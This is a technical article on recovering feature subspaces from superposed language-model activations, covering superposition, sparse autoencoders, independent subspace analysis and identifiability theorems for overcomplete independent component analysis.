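# Recovering subspaces from superposed activations when the dictionary is overcomplete and the groups are unknown

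## Activations as sparse sums of subspaces

Subspace recovery from superposed activations means starting with vectors from inside a neural network and finding the small subspaces from which the network built them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, though most of its mathematics comes from signal processing and statistics. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer, it computes an activation for each token position, which is a vector $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model still used in interpretability research, $d$ is 768; in the larger Mistral 7B it is 4,096. Single entries of $x$ seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input (such as the language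 of the text or the weekday it mentions) that affect $x$ in a consistent way.

### From directions to subspaces

The simplest account gives each feature one direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, where each weight is the strength of that feature on the current input. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. If few features are present at once, a network can represent more features than the space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

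Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They warned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

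When feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up part of the others, which is called interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is about 0.31. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, shows that projecting the stored vector onto the first feature's direction while a neighbour is also present gives 1.31 instead of 1. How much of this interference can be removed depends on the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), considers two sparse features that share a single dimension. Every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout that ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers almost all of that variance as the features become rarer. So recovering features is a nonlinear problem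 even if the network adds them linearly.

Some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in order around a circle, which lies in a plane, and does the same with the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also intervened on the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that these models use the circles to add days or months.

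Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane, so a two-dimensional feature has to meet a further condition, usually irreducibility. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, calls a random vector irreducible if no linear change of coordinates splits off a smaller part that is statistically independent of the rest. For language models, Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts of the coordinates, and they count a feature as reducible if its parts are independent or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of place names might be independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog might be parts that never occur together. Real features satisfy neither condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. The weekday circle scored as less reducible than typical clusters in the same model.

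### The model

From these definitions Engels and colleagues formulate the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis: an activation is a sum of sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features, far more of them than $d$, that lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. With a noise term added, as Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it, the model reads

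$$x = \sum_{g \in S} D_g z_g + \varepsilon .$$

Each $D_g$ is a $d \times b_g$ matrix. Its columns, called atoms, are the candidate directions from which activations are built. Together they form a block, which acts as one unit and spans the subspace of one feature. The vector $z_g$ holds the activation's $b_g$ coordinates in that subspace, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The support $S$ is the set of blocks active for this activation, and it is small compared with the total number of blocks $G$. For the weekday feature, the two columns of $D_g$ span the plane of the circle, and $z_g$ gives the position of Tuesday or Friday on that circle.

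The atoms of all the blocks make up the dictionary $D$. A dictionary is complete when it has exactly $d$ atoms and they are linearly independent. In superposition, the block dimensions add up to more than $d$, so the dictionary is overcomplete and $x = Dz$ has infinitely many solutions $z$ if it has any. The only reason to prefer one solution over another is that its support is smaller.

The blocks also have to keep some distance from each other. Dalili and Mahdavi require that any unit vector in one block and any unit vector in another have a cosine of at most $\mu$ in absolute value; the smallest such $\mu$ is the coherence of the blocks. The pentagon calculation then carries over to subspaces. If the atoms inside each block are orthonormal, projecting onto the first block gives

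$$D_1^\top x = z_1 + \sum_{g \in S,\, g \neq 1} D_1^\top D_g z_g + D_1^\top \varepsilon ,$$

and each term in the sum has length at most $\mu \lVert z_g \rVert$. With $s$ active blocks whose coordinates have length at most $t$, the interference is at most $(s-1)\mu t$. It grows with the number of active blocks and does not depend on how many blocks exist.

Dalili and Mahdavi train an autoencoder on layer 7 activations of GPT-2 Small, with 4,096 blocks of width 6 and 20 blocks active for each token. It has 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, or 32 atoms per dimension. They chose these numbers, which don't measure how many features GPT-2 has or how wide they are. The number of atoms is ordinary. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also uses dictionaries of 24,576 directions for GPT-2 Small, without blocks.

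Subspaces are a simplification, since the weekdays lie on a circle and don't fill the plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead models activations as an additive mixture of manifolds, where each activation is a sum of a few points, each from a different smooth low-dimensional curve or surface. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to one direction per feature. In general, each manifold lies in a flat subspace of some dimension $k_i$, and superposition arises when the $k_i$ add up to more than $d$. The subspace can have more dimensions than the manifold inside it, as with a circle, which is one-dimensional but spans a two-dimensional subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found such curves for ages and temperatures, and a paraboloid for colours. These findings show that some features are curved and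 multi-dimensional, but not that whole activations decompose this way. The paper presents the mixture as a working model and does not claim that networks satisfy it.

### What is unknown

The atoms, the grouping and the support on the right-hand side of the equation are all unknown. The grouping is the assignment of atoms to blocks, including the number of blocks and the size of each. The support changes from one activation to the next. If all three were known, ordinary least squares would give the coefficients. In the GPT-2 setting, 20 active blocks would leave 120 coordinates to fit to 768 numbers. Even with known blocks, finding the support for one activation means choosing 20 blocks out of 4,096, which can be done in about $7 \times 10^{53}$ ways. If only the atoms and the block size are known, there are more than $10^{72{,}000}$ ways to sort the 24,576 atoms into blocks of six.

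These unknowns raise three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is identifiability, meaning whether the distribution of activations determines the subspaces or whether two different dictionaries could generate the same data. If it does determine them, the second question is whether an algorithm can find them from a realistic number of activations in a realistic time. The third is inference, meaning how to find the support and coordinates of a new activation when the dictionary is known. Inference can still be hard. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) points out that selecting the best support exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The paper splits inference into finding which factors are present and finding where the activation lies within each one. The choice of factors is sparse, but the position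 within a factor can use all of its coordinates.

One part of the answer stays out of reach whatever the method. For any invertible matrix $A$ of size $b_g \times b_g$,

$$D_g z_g = (D_g A)(A^{-1} z_g) .$$

For any invertible matrix $A$, the atoms $D_g A$ with coordinates $A^{-1} z_g$ produce the same activation as $D_g$ and $z_g$ on every input, so we cannot distinguish the two pairs however much data we have. If the block has one atom, $A$ is a single number and only rescales the atom, but if the block is a plane, $A$ can also be any rotation. One analyst may run the first axis of the weekday plane through Monday and another may run it between Tuesday and Wednesday, and both have recovered the same feature. The model defines only the span of the block. To compare two recovered blocks with orthonormal atoms, one should therefore compare their projection matrices $D_g D_g^\top$, which rotations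 inside the block do not change, rather than their individual atoms.

A sensible penalty must not change when the axes within a subspace are rotated. The point $(1, 0)$ in a plane has Euclidean length 1, and the absolute values of its coordinates also sum to 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises that sum to about 1.41 but leaves the length unchanged. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, objected to the lasso, the standard method that penalises absolute values, because it may select different groups when a different orthonormal basis is used for the same group of variables. Fel and colleagues likewise conclude that a penalty for activations may depend on a block only through $\lVert z_g \rVert$.

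This freedom applies only within a block. Mixing atoms from two blocks still lets the dictionary reproduce every $x$, but an activation that needed one block now generally needs both, so the supports grow. Sparsity can therefore provide information about the grouping, as can independence between features.

### Sums and unions

A large literature studies a different model with a similar name, the union of subspaces, in which each data point lies in one subspace from a list and the task is to find out which. In the sum model, each activation contains contributions from several subspaces. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, show that if $x$ is a sum of contributions from $k$ out of $m$ subspaces, then $x$ also lies in a union of $\binom{m}{k}$ larger subspaces, each the sum of $k$ of the original ones.

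This translation is exact but does not make clustering practical. In the GPT-2 setting the union would consist of some $7 \times 10^{53}$ subspaces of dimension up to 120, while Dalili and Mahdavi train on 300 million tokens. A method that groups points from the same subspace and fits a plane through them would almost never find two points to group, except where a support recurs unusually often. Two activations that both represent a weekday share one term of the sum and may differ in the other nineteen. Eldar and Mishali avoid this difficulty by keeping the sum structure explicit. They treat the signal as a long vector of coordinates, mostly zero, whose nonzero entries fall in a few fixed blocks, and recover it from a smaller number of linear measurements. Superposition fits this picture if the 768 entries of an activation are treated as measurements of 24,576 hidden coordinates, except that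 Eldar and Mishali know both their subspaces and their measurements.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Interpretability researchers usually attack the problem with a sparse autoencoder, a one-layer network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. The units are called latents. In the standard form that Dalili and Mahdavi give, leaving out constant offsets, an encoder matrix $E$ turns the activation into a code $a$, and a decoder matrix $D$ turns the code back into an approximate activation:

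$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(E^\top x), \qquad \hat{x} = D a = \sum_j a_j d_j .$$

Each latent $a_j$ has one decoder direction $d_j$, which plays the part of an atom. Because of the ReLU a latent is never negative and can push only one way along its direction. Training adjusts $E$ and $D$ to minimise, over many activations,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - D a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1 , \qquad \lVert d_j \rVert_2 = 1 .$$

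The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values. It replaces the number of nonzero latents (called L0), which would be preferable to penalise but changes in jumps and so gives training no gradient to use. The constraint on the decoder directions prevents the network from reducing the penalty by making its latents tiny and its directions long. The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. If an activation has length $t$ along a single unit direction, the loss is lowest when the latent is $t - \lambda$.

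TopK sparsity avoids the shrinkage by dropping the penalty. The encoder computes all the latents, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. For example, the autoencoders in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) have eight latents per activation dimension and keep 64 latents for each activation. Under this rule, a latent can switch off because others are larger. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) replaces TopK after training with a fixed threshold, so that each latent can be computed separately. The threshold is chosen so that $k$ latents are active on average. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by average L0 and reconstruction error, whichever sparsity rule they use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) divides the reconstruction error by the error of always predicting the mean activation.

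In this model, the decoder estimates the atoms. The encoder infers their coefficients quickly, with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off, whereas sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. A flat sparse autoencoder, which applies sparsity to single latents, has no grouping and in effect puts every atom in its own block. Dalili and Mahdavi's 4,096 blocks come from a variant that selects whole blocks.

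### Two classical assumptions

Statisticians had methods for groups of directions long before anyone applied them to language models, but each of the two best known makes an assumption that activations appear to violate. Independent subspace analysis assumes a complete basis. In Theis's general form, the method looks for an invertible matrix $W$ such that the coordinates of $Wx$ split into independent, irreducible groups. It does not need to know the grouping or the group sizes in advance. But $W$ has only as many rows as $x$ has entries, so in 768 dimensions it can yield at most 128 subspaces of width six, whereas the GPT-2 setting has 4,096. Multiplying $x$ by $W$ gives the coordinates in every subspace, so there is no need to search for the active ones.

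The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin developed for regression, assumes a given grouping. In the notation for activations, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{g} D_g z_g \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{b_g}\, \lVert z_g \rVert ,$$

which sets whole blocks of coordinates to zero and leaves the others free. The objective makes sense however many atoms there are, so an overcomplete dictionary is no obstacle to writing it down. Its input, however, includes the matrices $D_g$, already sorted into blocks. In regression this costs nothing, because the statistician who codes a factor with several levels as a set of indicator variables knows which variables belong together. In a language model no one has done the coding. Independent subspace analysis then has no invertible matrix to look for, and the group lasso has no groups over which to sum its penalty.

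## Independent subspace analysis when the basis is complete

Suppose activations had a complete dictionary, so that $x = Dz$ with $D$ square and invertible. Then $W = D^{-1}$ would recover every coordinate of $z$. Independent component analysis (ICA) estimates $W$ without knowing $D$, assuming that the coordinates of $z$ are statistically independent. In signal processing, the coordinates are called sources and $D$ is called the mixing matrix. The standard example is a cocktail party, where $d$ microphones each record a different weighted sum of $d$ voices and the task is to recover each voice.

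Independent subspace analysis (ISA) relaxes the assumption that all entries of $Wx$ are independent, and requires only that they fall into mutually independent groups. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* (Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, 2007) illustrates this with a party where groups of guests talk about unrelated topics, so that voices within a group depend on each other but the groups are independent.

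Every $x$ satisfies this definition as it stands, because $W$ can be the identity and all $d$ entries can go in a single group. As Gutch and Theis (2012) point out in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, $x$ is then independent of the empty rest. Earlier work avoided the problem by fixing one size for all groups, but then the method applies only to data that consist of independent groups of that size. To test what happens on other data, Theis mixed a one-dimensional source with a two-dimensional one that can't be split further, and ran three standard ICA algorithms on the mixture 100 times. None of them recovered the mixing matrix in any run. When no fully independent coordinates exist, ICA returns coordinates that are as independent as possible, and which ones it returns depends on the algorithm.

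Theis's remedy is to require that every group also be irreducible, meaning that no independent part can be split off. The whole vector can then be a single group only if it cannot be split; otherwise it must be divided into its smallest independent parts, whatever their sizes.

### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

With this definition, Theis proved that if $x$ has finite covariance and no independent Gaussian component, then the decomposition exists and is unique up to two ambiguities. Groups of the same size can be reordered, and the coordinates inside a group can undergo any invertible linear transformation. Any block of a dictionary has the second ambiguity too, so the theorem determines the set of subspaces. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007) sketched the proof without restricting the group sizes, and Gutch and Theis later published a proof that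 needs only finite covariance.

Gaussian variables need separate treatment because rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance by any angle gives two independent Gaussians again, so no data could reveal the original pair. Theis extended the theorem by treating all Gaussian directions together as one subspace, which is unique even though the axes within it are not. Both conditions are easy to meet for activations, because their entries are bounded in practice and a feature that is zero on most tokens is very far from Gaussian.

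The theorem implies that nobody has to supply the grouping in the complete case, because the distribution of $x$ determines it along with the subspaces. Suppose one analyst splits a six-dimensional non-Gaussian vector into irreducible independent groups of sizes 1, 2 and 3, and another splits it into three such groups of size 2. At least one of them has made a mistake, because the distribution allows only one set of sizes. Gutch and Theis stress this point when they compare ISA with principal component analysis, where the data don't determine the dimensions of the subspaces.

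### Why the decomposition is unique

The proof compares two decompositions of the same data. If $Wx = s$ and $W'x = s'$ are both valid, then $s' = Ms$ with $M = W'W^{-1}$. This step requires $W$ to be invertible because it recovers $x$ from $s$. The rest of the proof shows that $M$ only reorders the groups and transforms coordinates within them.

When all groups have size one, this follows from a result that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved independently in 1953. Take independent variables $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and two weighted sums of them,

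$$L_1 = \sum_j a_j s_j, \qquad L_2 = \sum_j b_j s_j .$$

Let $L_1 = \sum_j a_j s_j$ and $L_2 = \sum_j b_j s_j$, where the $s_j$ are independent. The Darmois-Skitovich theorem states that if $L_1$ and $L_2$ are independent, then every $s_j$ with $a_j b_j \neq 0$ is Gaussian. Two sums that share a non-Gaussian $s_j$ are therefore dependent, even if they are uncorrelated.

The reason lies in the characteristic function $\mathbb{E}[e^{its_j}]$, which encodes the whole distribution of $s_j$. Write $\psi_j(t)$ for its logarithm. Independence of $L_1$ and $L_2$ means that, for all $t$ and $u$ near zero,

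$$\sum_j \psi_j(a_j t + b_j u) = \sum_j \psi_j(a_j t) + \sum_j \psi_j(b_j u).$$

Sources that appear in only one sum cancel. Taking differences of both sides repeatedly removes the others one at a time, until what is left must be a polynomial. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, trace the last steps to two older theorems. The first is that only constants and Gaussians have a characteristic function of the form $e^{p(t)}$ with $p$ a polynomial. The second is that if a sum of independent variables is Gaussian, so is each of its terms. The second theorem is needed for sources with proportional coefficients, because differencing can only remove them together.

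The Darmois-Skitovich theorem applies to any two entries of $s' = Ms$. If no source is Gaussian, no source can appear in both entries, so each column of $M$ has at most one nonzero entry. Since $M$ is also invertible, none of its columns is zero and no two columns have their nonzero entry in the same row, so $M$ is a permutation with rescaling. The theorem holds for any number of sources, even a thousand in a plane. Invertibility is needed only to go from "at most one nonzero entry per column" to "a permutation".

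For larger groups the entries of $M$ become blocks, and a block can be nonzero without being invertible, so a group may contribute to two outputs along different directions. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, handled groups of equal size with a multivariate version of the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. For unequal sizes, his 2006 proof orders the groups by dimension and reduces the problem to a single case. Suppose $s_1$ is irreducible with dimension $m$, $s_2$ is independent of $s_1$ and has smaller dimension, and $y = M_1 s_1 + M_2 s_2$ is another irreducible independent component of dimension $m$. Linear algebra and the irreducibility of $y$ show that $M_1$ is invertible. Factorising the joint characteristic function then shows that $M_2 = 0$, so $y$ is $s_1$ in other coordinates.

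### Finding groups of unknown size

Algorithms usually begin by whitening $x$, which means rescaling it linearly so that its covariance is the identity. Because the scale of each source is arbitrary, one can also assume that the sources have identity covariance, so $I = \mathrm{cov}(x) = DD^\top$. If $D$ is square, it must then be orthogonal, so $W = D^\top$ and the search narrows from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. A wide $D$ can also satisfy $DD^\top = I$, but its columns are then not orthogonal to each other, as with three equally long vectors at 120 degrees in the plane, suitably scaled. The whitened data would have identity covariance, as in the complete case, but $D^\top x$ would still return mixtures of the sources.

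Theis's algorithm then uses fourth-order cumulants, statistics that vanish for Gaussian data and also vanish whenever they combine variables from independent groups. For any $d \times d$ matrix $Q$, define

$$C_Q(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(x^\top Q x)\, x x^\top\bigr] - Q - Q^\top - \mathrm{tr}(Q)\, I .$$

Substituting $x = Dz$ gives $C_Q(x) = D\, C_{Q'}(z)\, D^\top$ with $Q' = D^\top Q D$. The matrix $C_{Q'}(z)$ is block-diagonal for every $Q$, with one block per group. Since $D$ is orthogonal, $D^\top C_Q(x) D = C_{Q'}(z)$, so the algorithm looks for one orthogonal matrix that block-diagonalises every $C_Q(x)$, a task called joint block diagonalisation. The substitution also holds for a wide $D$ with $DD^\top = I$, but $D^\top C_Q(x) D = C_{Q'}(z)$ depends on $D^\top D = I$ and so on a square $D$.

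Since the group sizes are unknown, Theis asks for the block structure with the largest number of blocks, which is the counterpart of irreducibility for matrices. With a finite sample, however, sampling error keeps every off-diagonal entry from being exactly zero, so the only exact solution is the trivial one, a single block of size $d$. To avoid it, the user must choose a threshold below which an entry counts as zero.

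In practice, Theis first makes the matrices as diagonal as possible, then reorders the coordinates so that the remaining large entries form blocks. He proved that a correct block diagonalisation, with suitable axes inside each block, is a local minimum of the ordinary diagonalisation cost, though that cost may have other minima. On 100 synthetic $40 \times 40$ matrices with heavy noise, the procedure recovered ten blocks with sizes from 1 to 6. It was less reliable on mixed data. With ten dimensions, groups of sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and $10^4$ samples, it split a two-dimensional source into two one-dimensional ones. The directions were right, and merging the two pieces restored the correct source. Theis also found the procedure quite sensitive to the threshold.

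Szabó and colleagues give conditions under which the same shortcut, ICA followed by grouping, is exact. Their separation theorem, which Jean-François Cardoso had conjectured in 1998, requires that for every unit vector $w$ the coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_m$ of a group satisfy

$$H\Bigl(\sum_i w_i u_i\Bigr) \geq \sum_i w_i^2\, H(u_i),$$

where $H$ is differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The correct subspaces can then be found among permutations of the ICA solution. Groups whose distribution is the same in every direction meet the condition, as do two-dimensional groups that look the same after a quarter turn. A feature spread evenly around a circle therefore qualifies. Seven equally spaced weekdays do not have the quarter-turn symmetry, which leaves their case open, since the known conditions are sufficient and not necessary.

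After ICA finds the coordinates, a dependence measure can group them. Szabó and Lőrincz (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, compute correlations between the cosines of the coordinates, link every pair whose correlations sum to more than a threshold, and take each connected set as a group. This avoids a search over partitions, and the computation grows at most with the square of the number of coordinates. They tested the method on 18- to 20-dimensional mixtures of two- or three-dimensional sources. With 20,000 samples, the error was between 0.5% and 0.75%, where zero means perfect separation into blocks. However, they had set the thresholds to good values beforehand, and in one of the three tests the best thresholds spanned only about a factor of two.

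Measures of pairwise dependence can miss a group. For example, if two bits come from fair coin tosses and a third records whether they agree, any two of the bits are independent, but the third is determined by the other two. The three bits therefore form one irreducible group that no pairwise measure can detect. Szabó and colleagues include sources of this kind among their test problems.

Doing ICA first also reduces accuracy. Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, studied methods that rely on covariances alone and proved that fitting one-dimensional components and then clustering them has a larger expected error than fitting the groups directly. Whitening first adds further error, because no later rotation can undo mistakes in the estimated covariance. However, Szabó and colleagues found that gradient methods may get stuck in poor local minima without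 ICA as a first step. Their largest experiments had 200 dimensions, 100,000 samples and known group sizes. GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions are well beyond that, but these are difficulties of scale and estimation, and by the theorem there is still one right answer to estimate.

### Three sources in a plane

A simple example shows what changes when sources outnumber dimensions. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be independent and non-Gaussian, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ in the plane:

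$$x = \begin{pmatrix} z_1 + z_3 \\ z_2 + z_3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To output $z_1$ alone, a row $w$ of $W$ must be orthogonal to both $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and only the zero vector is. The same holds for the other two sources, so no linear readout isolates any of the three. For example, the row $(1,-1)$ removes $z_3$ but returns $z_1 - z_2$. Giving $W$ three rows does not help, because $WD$ is then a $3 \times 3$ matrix of rank at most two, and a rescaled permutation has rank three.

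The Darmois-Skitovich theorem also rules out the weaker goal of two independent outputs, each some mixture of the sources. An invertible $2 \times 2$ matrix $W$ maps the three directions to three new directions, no two of them parallel. At most two can lie along the axes, so at least one source contributes to both outputs and would have to be Gaussian if the outputs were independent. Hence $x$ is irreducible in Theis's sense. The uniqueness theorem still applies, since it covers every random vector with finite covariance, and the unique decomposition is the whole plane as a single group.

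The argument extends to $d$ dimensions. Take more than $d$ independent non-Gaussian sources whose directions are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. To split $x$ into independent parts of dimensions $k$ and $d-k$, every source direction would have to lie in one of two complementary subspaces of those dimensions. The subspaces can contain at most $k$ and $d-k$ of the directions, or $d$ in total, so at least one source is left over. If GPT-2 activations fitted this model exactly, an ideal ISA algorithm would correctly return a single group of 768 dimensions, and we would learn nothing about the features from it. The distribution of $x$ may still determine the source directions, but no matrix $W$ can separate the sources.

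### Features that occur together

ISA also assumes that the groups are independent, which can fail even when the dictionary is complete. Pavan and Miranda consider independence usually valid, or at least approximately accurate, for practical source separation problems. That is plausible for voices from different conversations, but less so for features of text, because a text's subject determines which features appear. A text that mentions a weekday often mentions a month too, and features for French words are active almost only in French text. Lahat describes a similar effect in magnetic recordings of the brain, where signals can become dependent because they start and stop at similar times.

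The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens, with value $+1$ or $-1$ at random. If they were independent, both would be active on 0.01% of tokens. Suppose instead that the second is active on half the tokens where the first is, so that they coincide on 0.5%. Because the signs are random, their correlation is still zero and whitening does not register the link. Fourth-order cumulants do. With both features scaled to unit variance, the cumulant that joins them is

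$$\frac{P(\text{both active})}{p_1 p_2} - 1 = \frac{0.005}{0.01 \times 0.01} - 1 = 49,$$

while each feature's own cumulant is $1/0.01 - 3 = 97$. An algorithm that looks for blocks will put the two in the same one. This is not an error by its own standard, since no other choice of axes makes the two coordinates independent, and the pair is irreducible. But someone studying the model would call them two features, each with its own direction.

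Dependences of this kind also chain together. If weekdays depend on months and months depend on years, all three belong to one group, even if weekdays and years rarely occur together. With exact statistics, a single weak dependence merges two groups, and text has many weak dependences. With finite data, the analyst has to choose a threshold for which dependences count, so the group sizes would reflect that choice as much as the model. The theorem doesn't help choose the threshold because it concerns groups that are exactly independent.

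Two features that never occur on the same token are also dependent, but the formula above gives $-1$ for them, which is tiny next to 97 and hard to distinguish from noise. Theis's definition puts them in one group, while an algorithm with any sensible threshold would keep them apart. Engels and colleagues avoid this conflict for language models by also counting a feature as reducible when its parts never occur together.

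## Recovering directions when independent sources outnumber dimensions

A wide dictionary has no separating matrix $W$, but the distribution of $x$ can still determine the dictionary. The theory is most complete for blocks of width one, where $x = Dz$, the sources $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are independent, and $D$ has $m > d$ columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$. Statisticians call this problem overcomplete ICA.

Take again the three sources in a plane with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose we know these directions exactly. The activation $x = (3,3)$ is then consistent with $z = (3-c,\, 3-c,\, c)$ for every number $c$. If we also know that the sources are usually zero, $c = 3$ is a good guess, because it needs only one active source. But this guess has to be made separately for each activation, and no linear map can do that.

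*Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) gives separate conditions for three properties. A model is identifiable if the distribution of $x$ determines $D$ up to the order and scale of its columns. It is separable if a linear map can recover the sources from $x$, which requires at least as many dimensions as sources. It is unique if the distribution of $x$ determines both $D$ and the distributions of the sources.

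In an overcomplete model, the directions can be identifiable even when the source distributions are not unique. Suppose we add a fourth direction $(1,-1)$ to the plane. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 2 to $z_1$ and $z_2$ adds $2I$ to the covariance of $x$, and so does adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to $z_3$ and $z_4$. The two sets of sources have different distributions but give $x$ the same distribution.

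### Why it is enough that no two directions are collinear

If no source is Gaussian, $D$ is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns are collinear. Wang and Seigal (2026) state this result of Eriksson and Koivunen in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*. The condition is necessary because two sources on the same line add up to a single source on that line and cannot be separated using the data.

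For the other half, suppose that a second dictionary $D'$ with independent sources $z'$ gives the same distribution. In terms of the log characteristic functions $\psi_j$ and $\psi'_k$ of the two sets of sources, this means that for all $u$ near zero

$$\sum_j \psi_j(u^\top d_j) - \sum_k \psi'_k(u^\top d'_k) = 0 .$$

The repeated differencing used to prove the Darmois-Skitovich theorem works here too, and no step requires $D$ to be invertible. Suppose that $d'_1$ is collinear with no column of $D$. Shifting $u$ by a vector orthogonal to another direction but not to $d'_1$, then subtracting the unshifted equation, removes that other direction's term. Once all the other directions' terms are gone, $\psi'_1$ must be a polynomial, so the source $z'_1$ is Gaussian, contrary to assumption.

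*Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (2025) stresses that this condition, which puts no limit on the number of sources, is much weaker than linear independence of all the columns. If the features of GPT-2 were independent, one-dimensional and non-Gaussian, having 24,576 of them in 768 dimensions would not in principle prevent the recovery of their directions. Gaussian noise would not change this, because the directions of the non-Gaussian sources remain unique however many Gaussian sources accompany them, by an older theorem that Wang and Seigal use in their proof.

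### One Gaussian source

Two Gaussian sources make part of the dictionary ambiguous, as in the complete case. With exactly one, the answer depends on the dictionary. In the complete case Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that one Gaussian source does no harm. For the three directions in the plane it does. Wang and Seigal take three exponential variables $e_1, e_2, e_3$ (only two of which matter) and two standard Gaussians $g_1, g_2$, all independent, and write

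$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e_1 \\ e_2 - g_1 + g_2 \\ g_1 + g_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e_1 + g_1 \\ e_2 \\ g_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $e_1, e_2$ be non-Gaussian and $g_1, g_2$ Gaussian with equal variance, all mutually independent. Then
$$e_1(1,0) + (e_2 + g_2 - g_1)(0,1) + (g_1 + g_2)(1,1) = (e_1 + g_1)(1,0) + e_2(0,1) + g_2(1,2),$$
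since both sides equal $(e_1 + g_1 + g_2,\; e_2 + 2g_2)$. On each side the three sources are independent and only the last is Gaussian, but its direction is $(1,1)$ on the left and $(1,2)$ on the right.

The ambiguity arises because a Gaussian variable has no cumulants above the second order, so its direction $d_m$ leaves a trace only in the covariance of $x$. The covariance is a weighted sum of the matrices $d_j d_j^\top$, and the weights are unknown, since a non-Gaussian source may contain any amount of Gaussian noise. Another direction $b$ can therefore take the place of $d_m$ if

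$$b b^\top = d_m d_m^\top + \sum_{j<m} \lambda_j\, d_j d_j^\top$$

for some numbers $\lambda_j$, positive or negative. In the example, $bb^\top = 2d_3d_3^\top + 2d_2d_2^\top - d_1d_1^\top$ with $b = (1,2)$. Matrices of the form $bb^\top$ are the symmetric matrices of rank one, up to sign. Wang and Seigal's theorem says that a dictionary without collinear columns is identifiable, for every choice of sources with at most one Gaussian, if and only if the span of the $d_j d_j^\top$ contains no $bb^\top$ except those of its own columns.

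Counting equations shows how many atoms this allows. The space of symmetric $d \times d$ matrices has dimension $d(d+1)/2$, and for typical directions the $m$ matrices $d_j d_j^\top$ span an $m$-dimensional subspace. For $bb^\top$ to lie in that subspace, $b$ must satisfy $d(d+1)/2 - m$ quadratic equations, but it has only $d-1$ free parameters because its length does not matter. When the equations outnumber the parameters, which happens when $m \leq d(d-1)/2$, we expect no solutions besides the columns themselves. Wang and Seigal prove that almost every dictionary within this limit is identifiable. Above $d(d-1)/2 + 1$ atoms almost none is, and at exactly that number the outcome depends on $d$. For $d = 768$ the limit is 294,528 atoms, about twelve times the number in the GPT-2 dictionary.

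"Almost every" refers to directions drawn at random, and the features of a trained network need not resemble a random draw. Three atoms in one plane violate the condition in any dimension, because their three matrices span every symmetric matrix on that plane. Seven weekday directions around a circle would also violate it. The violation matters only if a source in the plane is Gaussian, and sparse features are not Gaussian. No known polynomial-time algorithm checks the condition for a given dictionary, and the computation required by the standard numerical approach grows at least as fast as $2^d$.

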